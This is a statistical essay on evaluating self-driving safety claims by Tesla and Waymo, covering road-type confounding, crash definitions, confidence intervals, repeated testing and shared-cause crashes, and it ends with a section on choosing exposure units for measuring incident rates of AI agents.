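Road type can have a large effect on collision rates. Tesla's own US baselines are one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. If a driving system were exactly as safe as the average driver on both kinds of road, but its users turned it on mostly on highways, it would look safer than the average driver across all roads.

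| | Collisions per million highway miles | Collisions per million other miles | Share of miles on highways | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other drivers | 0.67 | 1.98 | 30% | 1.59 |
| The system | 0.67 | 1.98 | 80% | 0.93 |

The system appears to crash 41% less, but only because of where people use it. Standardizing corrects for this by applying each group's own rates to one common mix of roads, much as Waymo's researchers do with map cells. Each group has 1.59 collisions per million miles if both do 30% of their driving on highways, and 0.93 if both do 80%, so the ratio is 1 in either case.

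Outsiders can now do this with real figures from Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence the company prepared for European regulators. *Article 39* gives North American collisions and miles by road type for January to October 2025. It compares Teslas using Full Self-Driving on the Hardware 4 computer to hand-driven Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Road type | Share of hand-driven miles | Share of system miles | By hand, major collisions per million miles | With the system | Reduction |
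|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 46% | 63% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 45% |
| Arterial | 10% | 11% | 0.46 | 0.14 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 33% | 22% | 0.76 | 0.38 | 50% |
| Local access | 11% | 4% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 40% |

Across all roads combined, the system has 61% fewer major collisions per mile than hand driving. The reduction is 48% when the system's results are adjusted to the mix of roads driven by hand, so road type explains part of the gap, but a substantial gap remains.

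The same correction reduces the advantage Tesla claims in Europe. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 12 collisions in 102 million km with the system on and 627 in 1,296 million km of hand driving, which Tesla presents as 4.1 times fewer collisions per kilometre. But 64% of the system's distance was on highways, against 45% for hand driving. Adjusted to the hand-driven mix of roads, the ratio falls to 3.1, and it is imprecise because there were only 12 collisions with the system on.

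A changing road mix can also make Tesla's safety record look worse. Motorhead calculates that the non-highway share of Full Self-Driving miles rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the rates Tesla published in November 2025, that shift would raise the overall collision rate by 7% even if the rate on each type of road stayed the same. Critics need to account for this before they attribute a drop in miles per collision to worse software.

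Before Tesla published figures by road type, outsiders had to infer them. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) adjusted Tesla's Autopilot crash rates from mid-2018 to early 2021 for road type. It drew on a study of 25 Teslas around Boston, in which 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of miles driven by hand. A separate study that put cameras in 3,500 drivers' cars had found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall used these figures and the overall crash rates to calculate each group's rate on each type of road, then weighted the results to match the national mix of 28% freeway driving. Before the adjustment, Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower than that of hand-driven Teslas with active safety features. After it, the rate was 10% lower overall and higher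 in two of the eleven quarters.

The result depends heavily on the factor of 2.01, which comes from crashes serious enough to report to police. At 2.3, Autopilot's advantage would disappear. Tesla's 2025 figures for hand-driven cars imply a factor of about 3.5 for major collisions, which would give Autopilot a third more crashes than hand driving. The camera study recorded slightly more airbag crashes per mile on freeways than off them, which implies a factor below 1, but there were only about nine such crashes. The two sources also define a freeway differently. Goodall's work is good evidence that differences in roads explain most of the 43%, but it doesn't reliably show whether Autopilot was slightly better or slightly worse than hand driving.

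### Airbags against tow trucks

The Reuters (2026) investigation *Why Tesla's AI trainers don't trust its self-driving tech - or its safety stats*, published in May, included a review of Tesla's method. Its main statistical finding is that Tesla's airbag crashes differ in severity from the tow-away crashes used to calculate the US average.

Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using only airbag crashes on both sides. He found that Teslas using Full Self-Driving or Autopilot went about three times farther between crashes, rather than the claimed ten. Two other researchers checked the calculation. Benedetti said the lower figure still doesn't mean the system is three times safer, because the method has other flaws.

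Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and 10 of them called the result misleading marketing. Two senators raised the same objections in a June letter to NHTSA, released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. On its website, Tesla explains that it uses the tow-away sample because about 72% of crashes in the main alternative database involve only property damage. That is a fair reason, but the tow-away sample also records airbag deployments, and Tesla does not explain why it ignores them.

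Benedetti's calculation applies to the older claim, but the November method has the same mismatch, so a similar correction seems reasonable. Dividing 5.7 by three gives 1.9, or 48% fewer collisions.

That correction may be somewhat too large. Tesla counts crashes in which any explosive restraint fires, which can include seat belt tensioners that fire in crashes too mild for an airbag. An airbag-only rate for other cars would leave those milder crashes out. Tesla's "7x" figure implies a US average of roughly 700,000 miles per major collision. Tripling that gives 2.1 million, close to the 2.2 million for hand-driven Teslas with active safety features. If the tripled figure were right, newer cars with automatic braking would be barely better than the average American car, which is hard to believe.

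Tesla also says the system could save more than 32,000 lives a year. According to Reuters, that figure assumes that Teslas at least seven times safer replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

### Newer cars and older drivers

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility figures cited by Reuters. Nearly all carmakers added features such as automatic emergency braking in the years between, so any new car would share some of Tesla's advantage over the national average.

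Tesla's regulatory data suggest how much differences between cars and drivers can distort a comparison. Its earliest cars, which lack active safety features, had 1.18 major collisions per million miles in 2025. Newer Teslas driven by hand had 0.51, or 57% fewer, on almost the same mix of roads. The safety features may not explain the whole difference, since people who drive a decade-old Tesla may differ from those who drive a new one. Full Self-Driving explains none of it, because it was off.

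*New Tesla FSD safety data*, by Carnegie Mellon University engineering professor Phil Koopman, uses highway figures from November 2025 to show how comparing unlike cars distorts the result. Teslas with FSD on drove 8.9 million miles per major collision, compared with 5 million for newer Teslas driven by hand and 1.5 million for US drivers. The FSD figure is 5.9 times the figure for US drivers but only 1.8 times the figure for newer Teslas driven by hand, so most of the advantage over US drivers is present without FSD.

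Tesla owners may also be safer drivers than average, or drive in safer places. Koopman notes that Tesla's oldest cars went 776,000 miles per major collision off highways, compared with 505,000 for US vehicles of about the same age. He suggests both explanations for the difference, along with crashes missing from Tesla's count. The airbag mismatch is another possible explanation, and could account for the whole difference.

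Age is the only driver characteristic with usable numbers. Goodall used a survey of 424 Tesla owners in which fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of US licensed drivers. Drivers under 25 crash about twice as often as average. Reweighting Tesla's crash rates to the national age profile raised them by about 11%, a modest correction that would lower the 5.7 to about 5.2. The survey also covered owners, who are not always the people driving.

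Tesla is right to prefer comparing Teslas with Teslas, because this removes much of the difference in cars and owners, but some difference remains. Tesla's regulatory evidence limits the Full Self-Driving group to cars with the latest computer and includes no such limit for the hand-driven group, so the first group is probably newer. Koopman calculates that 6.4 billion miles across 2.9 million equipped US cars is only about 2,200 miles per car. Many owners evidently use the system little or not at all, and those who use it a lot may drive differently.

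### When the driver takes over

Drivers choose when to use the system and can turn it on or off during a trip. Goodall cites research showing that people often switched Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare for an exit, which are riskier than staying in lane. Koopman adds that Full Self-Driving reportedly turns itself off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for people. These riskier miles then count as manual driving, which lowers the system's incident rate and raises the rate it is compared with.

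Standardizing by road type can't remove this effect, because hard and easy moments occur on the same road. In an invented example, Teslas cover 100 million miles, of which 10 million are hard. The system and its drivers each have 1 collision per million easy miles and 5 per million hard ones. Drivers use the system for half of the easy miles but a fifth of the hard ones.

| | Easy miles | Hard miles | Collisions | Per million miles |
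|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 45 million | 2 million | 55 | 1.17 |
| By hand | 45 million | 8 million | 85 | 1.60 |

The system appears to have 27% fewer collisions, but Tesla tells the European regulators that it cannot control its fleet data for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. It calls the results it gives them "observational associations", which is more careful than the wording on its public page.

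Some selection effects work in the opposite direction. Koopman mentions anecdotal reports of drunk people relying on the system to get home. If that is common, the system's miles include some with unusually poor supervision.

Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure the driver and the software together. Reuters' researchers object that Tesla is comparing one human driver with another who has help, while its executives describe the comparison as technology against humans. In its own submission, Tesla attributes its low collision rates partly to drivers who take over when necessary. The joint result is the right one for an owner deciding whether to turn the system on, but it is little evidence of how safe the car would be with nobody at the wheel. If software would crash every 50,000 miles on its own and drivers catch 99% of its failures, the result is one collision per 5 million miles.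 The result is the same if the software would crash every 500,000 miles and drivers catch 90%, although the first system would crash ten times as often as a robotaxi.

Insurance claims avoid the problem of switching because they cover all of a car's mileage, whether the system was on or off. Koopman points out that Teslas have unremarkable records for injury and medical claims. This is limited evidence against Full Self-Driving, which accounts for only about 7% of the miles in Tesla's 2025 data. If the system prevented about half of the major collisions on those miles, the fleet's total would fall by only about 3%, which ordinary differences between makes of car would hide.

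### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

Analysts can adjust only for what somebody measured. For the rest they can ask how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to produce the whole result. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017 for medical studies, answers this with one number. If R is the ratio between the two rates, written so that it is above 1, then:

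**E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))**

For the original claim, R is 5.74. Multiplying 5.74 by 4.74 gives 27.2, whose square root is 5.2, and adding 5.74 gives an E-value of about 11. To explain the claim away, some hidden condition would have to be at least 11 times as common in other people's driving as in driving with the system, and make a collision at least 11 times as likely. If one of these ratios is below 11, the other has to be higher.

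| Comparison | Ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| System against US drivers, off highways | 5.74 | 11.0 |
| The same, reduced threefold | 1.91 | 3.2 |
| System against hand-driven Teslas, standardized by road type | 1.93 | 3.3 |

The E-value addresses only confounding. A value of 11 suggests strong protection against it, since few single traffic conditions have such a large effect. But the formula assumes that both sides counted the same kind of event, and here they did not. It also doesn't account for crashes that never reach Tesla's database. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which, by Tesla's account, the car was too badly damaged to send data.

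After the threefold reduction, a hidden difference of 3.2 on each link is enough to explain the claim, and ordinary conditions can reach that. In the worked example on road type, non-highway driving was 3.5 times as common among other drivers and roughly tripled the collision rate. The reduced claim already covers only non-highway roads, so some other condition would have to explain it, possibly vehicle age. Cars without active safety features are absent from the system's miles, which makes one link so strong that the other needs to be only about 1.9. Off highways, Tesla's oldest cars crash 2.1 times as often as its newer ones. Age could therefore explain the reduced claim if most US cars were as far behind as those early Teslas, but that probably overstates how far behind most US cars are.

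The comparison within Tesla's fleet has nearly the same E-value, but it is harder to explain by hidden differences because the cars and owners are more alike. The most likely hidden difference is that drivers take over in hard moments. In the invented example, hard miles were 3.5 times as common in hand driving and five times as dangerous. Both ratios exceed the E-value of 3.3, but they produced a reduction of only 27%, compared with 48% in Tesla's data, because hard miles were a small part of the total. A hidden difference as strong as the E-value can fully explain a result only in the worst case. For this difference to explain the full 48%, drivers would have to avoid using the system in hard moments more consistently than in the example, or those moments would have to be more common or more dangerous.

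Koopman said in November 2025 that "we can conclude nothing useful" from Tesla's report, and that a fair comparison might find the system more dangerous than driving by hand. That was a reasonable verdict on the comparison with US drivers. Tesla has since published counts by road type, which support a slightly stronger conclusion. Supervised use more likely than not reduces major collisions, though the reduction could be anywhere from slight to about half.

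## What small counts and repeated updates can show

Tesla's European comparison includes only 12 collisions with the system on, and Waymo's claim about serious injuries depends on three crashes. Two equally safe fleets will rarely have the same number of crashes over the same distance, so part of any difference between two rates is luck, and luck can matter more when the counts are small.

### How far a count can stray

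Analysts usually model this luck with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate. If a fleet would have m crashes on average over some distance, the chance that it has exactly k is:

**probability of k crashes = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!**

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. A fleet that averages four crashes a month will have exactly four in only 20% of months, and one or none in 9%.

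A 95% confidence interval reverses the calculation by starting with the observed count and finding which averages could plausibly have produced it. The lower end is the average that would give a count at least this high only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the average that would give a count this low or lower only 2.5% of the time.

| Observed crashes | 95% interval for the average | As a difference from the observed count |
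|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | −79% to +192% |
| 12 | 6.2 to 21.0 | −48% to +75% |
| 27 | 17.8 to 39.3 | −34% to +45% |
| 183 | 157 to 212 | −14% to +16% |

Dividing both ends of the interval for the crash count by the miles driven gives an interval for the rate. Dividing them by the number of crashes expected from human drivers gives an interval for the rate ratio, provided there are enough human data that chance hardly affects them. Waymo tested this with 34 airbag crashes over 71 million miles. The interval barely changed once the human data covered more than 100 million miles, because nearly all the uncertainty came from the small number of Waymo crashes.

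If both crash counts are small, the analyst adds them together. Two fleets with equal crash rates should split the total in proportion to their miles, so a split unusually far from that proportion is evidence that the rates differ.

### The rule of three and RAND's 275 million miles

A fleet with no crashes has an observed rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher. With k = 0, the Poisson formula reduces to e^(−m). Setting this to 5% gives m = ln 20, or about 3. An average above 3 would produce at least one crash more than 95% of the time, which gives the rule of three:

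**95% upper limit on the rate = 3 ÷ exposure, when no events have occurred**

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organization RAND, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

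That figure is a minimum for a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet whose true death rate was 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. At 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in mid-2026, that would take more than 50 years.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 almost match RAND's figure, but they include at least two fatal crashes. The website Humanoid Liability describes one in San Francisco in 2025, when a speeding Tesla hit an empty Waymo stopped at a red light. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* mentions a motorcyclist who hit the back of a turning Waymo that September and landed in the path of another car. Neither death appears to have been Waymo's fault, but the human rate also includes deaths that the other party caused.

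Each fatal crash raises the mileage needed. RAND's rate is also a poor match for a fleet's crash count because it counts deaths, and a two-car crash that kills one person involves two drivers. Teoh and colleagues provide a better benchmark. In the cities they studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

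| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed against RAND's rate | Miles needed against the local involvement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

At the local rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements in fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo had two, which is 67% fewer, but the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer to 21% more. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The evidence favors Waymo but is not conclusive, and it would be weaker if the count had missed a fatal crash.

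### Three serious crashes where people would have had 58

Waymo reports a reduction of 94.82% and 55 fewer crashes, which together imply 58 expected crashes (55 ÷ 0.9482 = 58) and 3 observed. The city percentages imply that two of the three were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix. The category includes deaths, so the two fatal crashes are probably among the three.

The interval for a count of 3 is 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing by 57.9, the expected count before rounding, gives a rate ratio between 0.01 and 0.15, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. This is strong evidence of a large reduction in crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, even at the low end of that range.

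The result is weaker evidence for the exact size of the reduction. Waymo's announcement also expressed it as "20x fewer". The unrounded ratio is 19, one more crash would make it 14, and the interval runs from about 7 to 94. The percentage changes much less over the same range, so "at least 85% fewer" would be a safer headline.

The result for serious crashes doesn't necessarily apply to deaths. Waymo could prevent most serious injuries and still have an ordinary death rate if its few serious crashes were unusually lethal. That may be unlikely, but a combined count of deaths and injuries can't rule it out when most of the cases are injuries.

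The count of three may also rise. Waymo classes a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's federal report of a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, near Phoenix. A speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo, and the SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's implied Phoenix count did not rise that quarter. The police may have rated the injury as less severe, or their report may not have arrived. Missing reports are unlikely to overturn the finding, because even with ten additional crashes the reduction would be 78% (interval 62% to 88%).

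The results for individual cities are much less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had no serious crashes there. By the rule of three, its true rate, as a fraction of the human rate, could be as high as 3 divided by the number of serious crashes expected from human drivers.

| City | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo | Highest plausible rate ratio |
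|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10.1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Austin | 3.6 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 0 | 1.6 |

Atlanta's perfect record is therefore compatible with a rate 60% above the human one. In June, Waymo highlighted that it had had no serious crashes there, compared with an expected 1.2 for typical drivers. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none. Waymo's lower rates of injury and airbag crashes in Atlanta are much better evidence of its safety there. According to The Machine Record, Waymo has since reported crashes with alleged serious injuries in Los Angeles in September and in Atlanta in October, so later updates may end one or both of the perfect records.

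Small counts can also make a good fleet look bad. IIHS reported that Waymo vehicles crashed 4% more often than human drivers in Austin. That figure is based on two crashes, and its interval runs from 87% fewer to nearly four times as many.

### The latest quarter

Waymo's cumulative figure becomes more precise as data accumulate, but less sensitive to recent changes. If Waymo's injury-crash rate had doubled in April 2026 and stayed at that level through June, the reduction for those three months would have been about 62%, but the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 78%.

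Waymo's data imply 122 injury crashes through December 2025, 156 through March 2026 and 183 through June. Subtracting each total from the next gives an implied 34 crashes in the first quarter of 2026 and 27 in the second.

| Period | Miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles (95% interval) | Airbag crashes | Per million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through December 2025 | 170.7 million | 122 | 0.71 (0.59 to 0.85) | 48 | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.37) |
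| January to March 2026 | 44.5 million | 29 | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.94) | 17 | 0.38 (0.22 to 0.61) |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 million | 27 | 0.53 (0.35 to 0.77) | 14 | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.46) |

The middle row excludes Atlanta because the December total also excluded it. Including Atlanta would have put all of the city's earlier miles and crashes into a single quarter.

The injury rate appears to be falling, but chance could explain the difference. The latest quarter has 19% of all the miles, so at a constant rate it would have had about 34 of the 183 injury crashes, but it had 27. Its rate was 0.75 times the earlier rate, with an interval from about 0.5 to 1.1. Waymo may also have revised older cases between updates, and some injury claims may arrive late, which would make the newest quarter look better than it was.

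Analysts should calculate Waymo's crashes for a quarter by subtracting the previous cumulative count from the new one, but they should not calculate the crashes expected from human drivers this way. Waymo lowered several human benchmarks between March and June, including San Francisco's from 7.25 injury crashes per million miles to 6.71. The total expected from human drivers rose by only 161 because the new rates also reduced the expected crashes for earlier miles. Applying the June rates to the quarter's miles in each city gives about 202 expected crashes. On that basis, Waymo had 87% fewer injury crashes in the quarter than expected from human drivers, with an interval from 81% to 91%.

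### When the software or the city changes

Even a precise past rate may not describe the cars on the road today, because an update can change how all of Waymo's cars drive within days. Earlier miles are still relevant if most of the driving behavior carries over and the company tests each update well, but crash data alone can't establish either condition. Waymo points out that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. More than a third of all miles come from the first half of 2026.

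How soon a bad update would show up depends on which outcome is counted. At 4 million miles a week and 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would expect about 11 injury crashes in four weeks, or about 22 if an update doubled the rate. An analyst who raised an alarm at 18 or more would catch the doubling about 85% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time when the rate had not changed.

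The same test for serious-injury crashes would need almost five years of driving, because Waymo has had so few. Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then. Anyone monitoring these updates therefore has to rely on more frequent events, such as minor injuries or hard braking, and on evidence that these events predict serious crashes.

A new city raises a similar problem by changing the cars' surroundings. Miles driven in Phoenix are good evidence that the cars can handle a red light in Atlanta, but poor evidence of how they handle Atlanta's particular junctions or summer storms. Pooling results across cities hides the difference because Atlanta supplies only 3% of Waymo's miles. If Waymo's injury crash rate in Atlanta had equaled the human rate, Waymo would have had about 49 more injury crashes, and its overall reduction would still have been 77%.

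### When to announce, and what

Waymo has published its comparison at least ten times. Its release notes list six versions from September 2024 to September 2025. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covers the next version, and three more followed in 2026. Each release gives a company another chance to find a favorable result.

Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers, who would have 10 crashes on average by a first check and 20 by a second. The company will announce that its cars are safer if chance would produce a count that low less than 5% of the time, which means 4 or fewer crashes at the first check or 12 or fewer at the second. If the company looks only at the second check, it has a 3.9% chance of wrongly announcing that its cars are safer. If it looks at both, the chance is 5.7%, because some fleets have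 a low enough count at the first check but not at the second.

The risk of a false finding keeps growing with further looks at accumulating data. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated this risk in 1969 for equally spaced looks, using the usual 95% standard each time. About half of the false findings would favor the fleet.

| Number of looks | Chance of any false finding | Chance of falsely finding the fleet safer |
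|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 8% | 4% |
| 5 | 14% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 10% |
| 20 | 25% | 12% |

Testing several cities or outcomes has a similar effect. With five separate cities, a fleet no safer than human drivers has a 12% chance of appearing significantly safer in at least one of them, even if the data are checked only once. A company that then leads with its best result will tend to exaggerate even a real advantage, because luck helps determine which result is best.

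Which cities are pooled also matters. Until June 2025, Waymo published a combined result for Phoenix and San Francisco, then replaced it with one for all cities with enough miles. Waymo left Atlanta out of its data through December 2025 because the limited mileage meant the results were "not yet statistically significant". It added the city in the next update, after the results became significant.

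It is fair to require a minimum mileage before adding a city to the total, but not a statistically significant result. A significance rule would add a city early if it happened to have few injuries at first, and would leave out a city with bad early luck until its record improved. The effect here was trivial, since the overall injury reduction through June is 82% with or without Atlanta, but it could matter more as Waymo adds cities. Miami is not yet in the total, and The Machine Record lists a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach that seriously injured a cyclist. A car knocked the cyclist down, and the bicycle hit a stationary Waymo.

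None of this casts doubt on Waymo's main results. If its cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of three or fewer serious crashes with 58 expected would be far below one in a billion billion, so looking at the data ten or even a thousand times would not change the conclusion. Waymo also has limited control over when it updates its results, because the updates follow NHTSA's publication schedule. Repeated looks matter for close results, such as those for deaths, a new city or two rival fleets.

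The simplest remedy is to choose the main outcome, the cities and the dates before seeing the data. Waymo does part of this. It publishes benchmarks in advance and says it waits to test an outcome until earlier calculations suggest it has enough miles. A company that tests at several dates can also require stronger evidence each time. With ten equally spaced tests, a significance threshold of about 1% for each keeps the overall risk of a false finding at 5%.

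A sequential test allows any number of looks. The analyst first picks a rate ratio r to test against a ratio of 1, and then calculates:

**strength of evidence = r^k × e^((1 − r) × E)**

Here k is the number of crashes so far and E is the number expected from human drivers. The result is how many times more probable the record is if the fleet crashes at r times the human rate than if it crashes at the human rate. If the fleet is no safer than human drivers, the chance that the result ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks.

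With r set at 0.5, Waymo's serious-crash record scores more than 400 billion. Its record on deaths scores about 5, assuming two fatal crashes and six expected, which is below the passing score of 20. With no third fatal crash, it would reach 20 at about 400 million miles. A single test would have needed 286 million miles, a total Waymo would have passed around the end of July 2026. The repeated test requires more miles because it allows the company to check the results at any time. A company that announced success on deaths as soon as it passed 286 million miles would be checking repeatedly but using a threshold meant for a single check.

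### Crashes with a shared cause

All these calculations assume that crashes are independent. That is reasonable for human drivers, since one person's mistake in Phoenix doesn't cause another's in Austin. But cars that run the same software can fail together. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and this seems to have caused several crashes, according to Understanding AI.

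The Poisson interval is too narrow when crashes share a cause, because several crashes with the same cause provide little more information than one. If a fleet has 40 independent crashes, the 95% interval is 29 to 54. If the 40 crashes came from 10 software faults that each caused four, the effective count is 10, with an interval of 4.8 to 18.4. Multiplying by four gives 19 to 74 crashes, which is about twice as wide. In general, if every fault causes c crashes, the interval widens by a factor of roughly the square root of c. Analysts can correct for this by grouping crashes by cause before calculating the interval, but outsiders can do so only if the company discloses which crashes share a cause.

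The two known fatal Waymo crashes happened months apart and in different ways, so clustering probably has little effect on the interval for serious injuries. The larger uncertainty is a shared failure that hasn't happened yet. As an invented example, suppose a fleet-wide fault occurs on average once every 500 million miles and causes 50 serious crashes each time. A fleet would have a 58% chance of driving Waymo's 271 million miles without encountering it. Yet the fault would add 0.1 serious crashes per million miles to the long-run average, and Waymo's true reduction would be 48% instead of 95%. A company can lower this risk by sending each update to a few cars first, but the published interval of 85% to 99% doesn't account for such a fault.

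## Choosing a unit of exposure for AI agents

AI agents have no unit of exposure equivalent to the mile for cars. A mile is the same length for a robotaxi and a human driver, whatever their speed, and covering it is usually the purpose of the trip. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for instance by editing a file, running a command or sending an email. Each such action is a tool call, and a file search and a bank transfer both count as one. A session, one continuous piece of work for a user, can last seconds or hours.

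The amount of work in a session also changes over time. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects logs from software developers who agreed to publish their work with coding agents. The first release, in April 2026, averaged about 59 tool calls per session. By September, after the collection had tripled in size, the average was about 111. If every tool call carried the same risk throughout, the incident rate per session would have risen by almost 90% just because sessions had more tool calls.

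### The candidate units

| Unit | What it measures | Who can count it | How a company could lower its rate without preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | How many people have the product | The company that sells it | Count people who hardly use it |
| Session | Separate pieces of work | The company that runs the agent | Start new sessions more often |
| Task | Jobs that users wanted done | Nobody automatically, since someone must decide where a job begins and ends | Split one job into several |
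| Tool call | Actions | The model's developer and the company that runs the agent | Have the agent take many small steps |
| Token (a word or part of one) | Text that the model reads and writes | The model's developer, which often bills by it | Make the model write longer reasoning |
| Clock hour | Time during which the system is working | The company that runs the agent | Leave agents idling |
| Agent-hour | Working time added up over all copies of the agent | The company that runs the agent | Run more copies than the job needs |
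| Hour of equivalent human work | How long a person would need for the same job | Researchers, by estimation | Estimate generously |

The number of users is the easiest figure to find and the least informative. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) puts average use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, at 20 hours a week, but in a user count someone who tried it once counts the same as someone who runs it all day.

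Tokens and spending are also imperfect measures of exposure. Token counts have grown partly because newer models write long reasoning before they answer, and spending understates growth in use when prices fall. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an AI version of deaths per vehicle-mile. They combined user numbers, messages, tokens and business spending into an index of AI use, which rose about 19-fold from 2023 to 2025, while their index of incidents rose less than fourfold. The rise in use would be 34-fold without ChatGPT's user numbers and 15-fold without Gemini's. They do not give an absolute rate because their incident index mixes real harms with lawsuits and blocked misuse.

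Hours of equivalent human work are the unit most like a mile driven. A faster model or a larger team of agents doesn't change how long a person would have needed, and the unit would allow a comparison with human workers if anyone recorded the workers' errors in the same way. But somebody has to estimate the human time for every job. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, does this for its own test tasks, and estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but nobody has timed people on the millions of jobs that users give to agents.

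### What Anthropic can count

The most detailed public figures on agent exposure come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other businesses use to build agents on its models, and had Claude classify them. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic also measured turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

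The study needed both sources because Anthropic cannot reliably tell which of the API requests it receives from a customer's agent belong to the same session. The customer may know, but only for its own agents. For much agent use, therefore, no single company has all the data needed to calculate a rate per session.

Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to jobs with many steps, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose 100 coding jobs take 100 tool calls each, all reversible, and another 100 jobs each consist of sending one email. About 1% of the tool calls are irreversible, but half of the jobs include one. We therefore can't infer from the 0.8% figure what share of jobs involve an irreversible action. The figure may also include actions in tests, because Anthropic often cannot distinguish simulated actions from real ones.

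The published turn lengths do not give total hours either. Suppose that out of 1,000 turns, 900 last 45 seconds, 99 last five minutes and one lasts 45 minutes. Multiplying the median of 45 seconds by 1,000 gives 12.5 hours, but the agent worked for just over 20 hours. Outsiders can calculate an hourly rate only if the company publishes the total or the mean.

### One count, three rates

In Anthropic's June study of Claude Code, a typical session had about four turns, with around 10 actions in each. If each action is one tool call, the average turn lasts 90 seconds, and a million such sessions produce 20 incidents, the sessions would contain 40 million tool calls and 100,000 agent-hours. The incident rate would then be 20 per million sessions, 0.5 per million tool calls or 200 per million agent-hours.

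None of these units is more correct than the others, but product changes affect them differently. Each row below shows one change to the starting point. In every row, the agents do the same work and cause the same 20 incidents.

| Change | Per million sessions | Per million tool calls | Per million agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.5 | 200 |
| The model works twice as fast | 20 | 0.5 | 400 |
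| Subagents share the work | 20 | 0.33 | 100 |
| Only irreversible tool calls count as exposure | 20 | 62.5 | 200 |

A model that works twice as fast finishes the same tasks in 50,000 agent-hours, so its hourly rate doubles although no task has become riskier. Such a speedup is realistic, since Anthropic sells a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly, though the hourly rate would rise less if the agent spends much of its time waiting for commands to finish. The hourly rate still helps a manager decide how many people need to watch the agents, because twice as many incidents would occur during each shift.

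Subagents are extra copies of an agent that the main agent gives part of a job. Baumann and colleagues found them in 48% of Claude Code sessions. The third row assumes that subagents repeat some reading and checking, which doubles the agent-hours and increases tool calls by half. The rate per agent-hour halves. If working in parallel also halves the time to finish, the rate per clock hour doubles. A company could describe the same product as twice as safe or twice as dangerous, depending on which hours it used. If the subagents divided the work without repeating any of it, the agent-hours and the rate per agent-hour would stay the same.

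The last row applies the API study's 0.8% figure to the 40 million tool calls, which gives 320,000 irreversible calls. Dividing the incidents by 320,000 instead of 40 million makes the rate 125 times higher. This assumes that all 20 incidents came from irreversible actions. If five came from reversible actions, an analyst would have to remove them from the count, and the rate would be about 94 times the original. The rate also depends on the classifier, since doubling the share of actions labeled irreversible to 1.6% would halve the rate.

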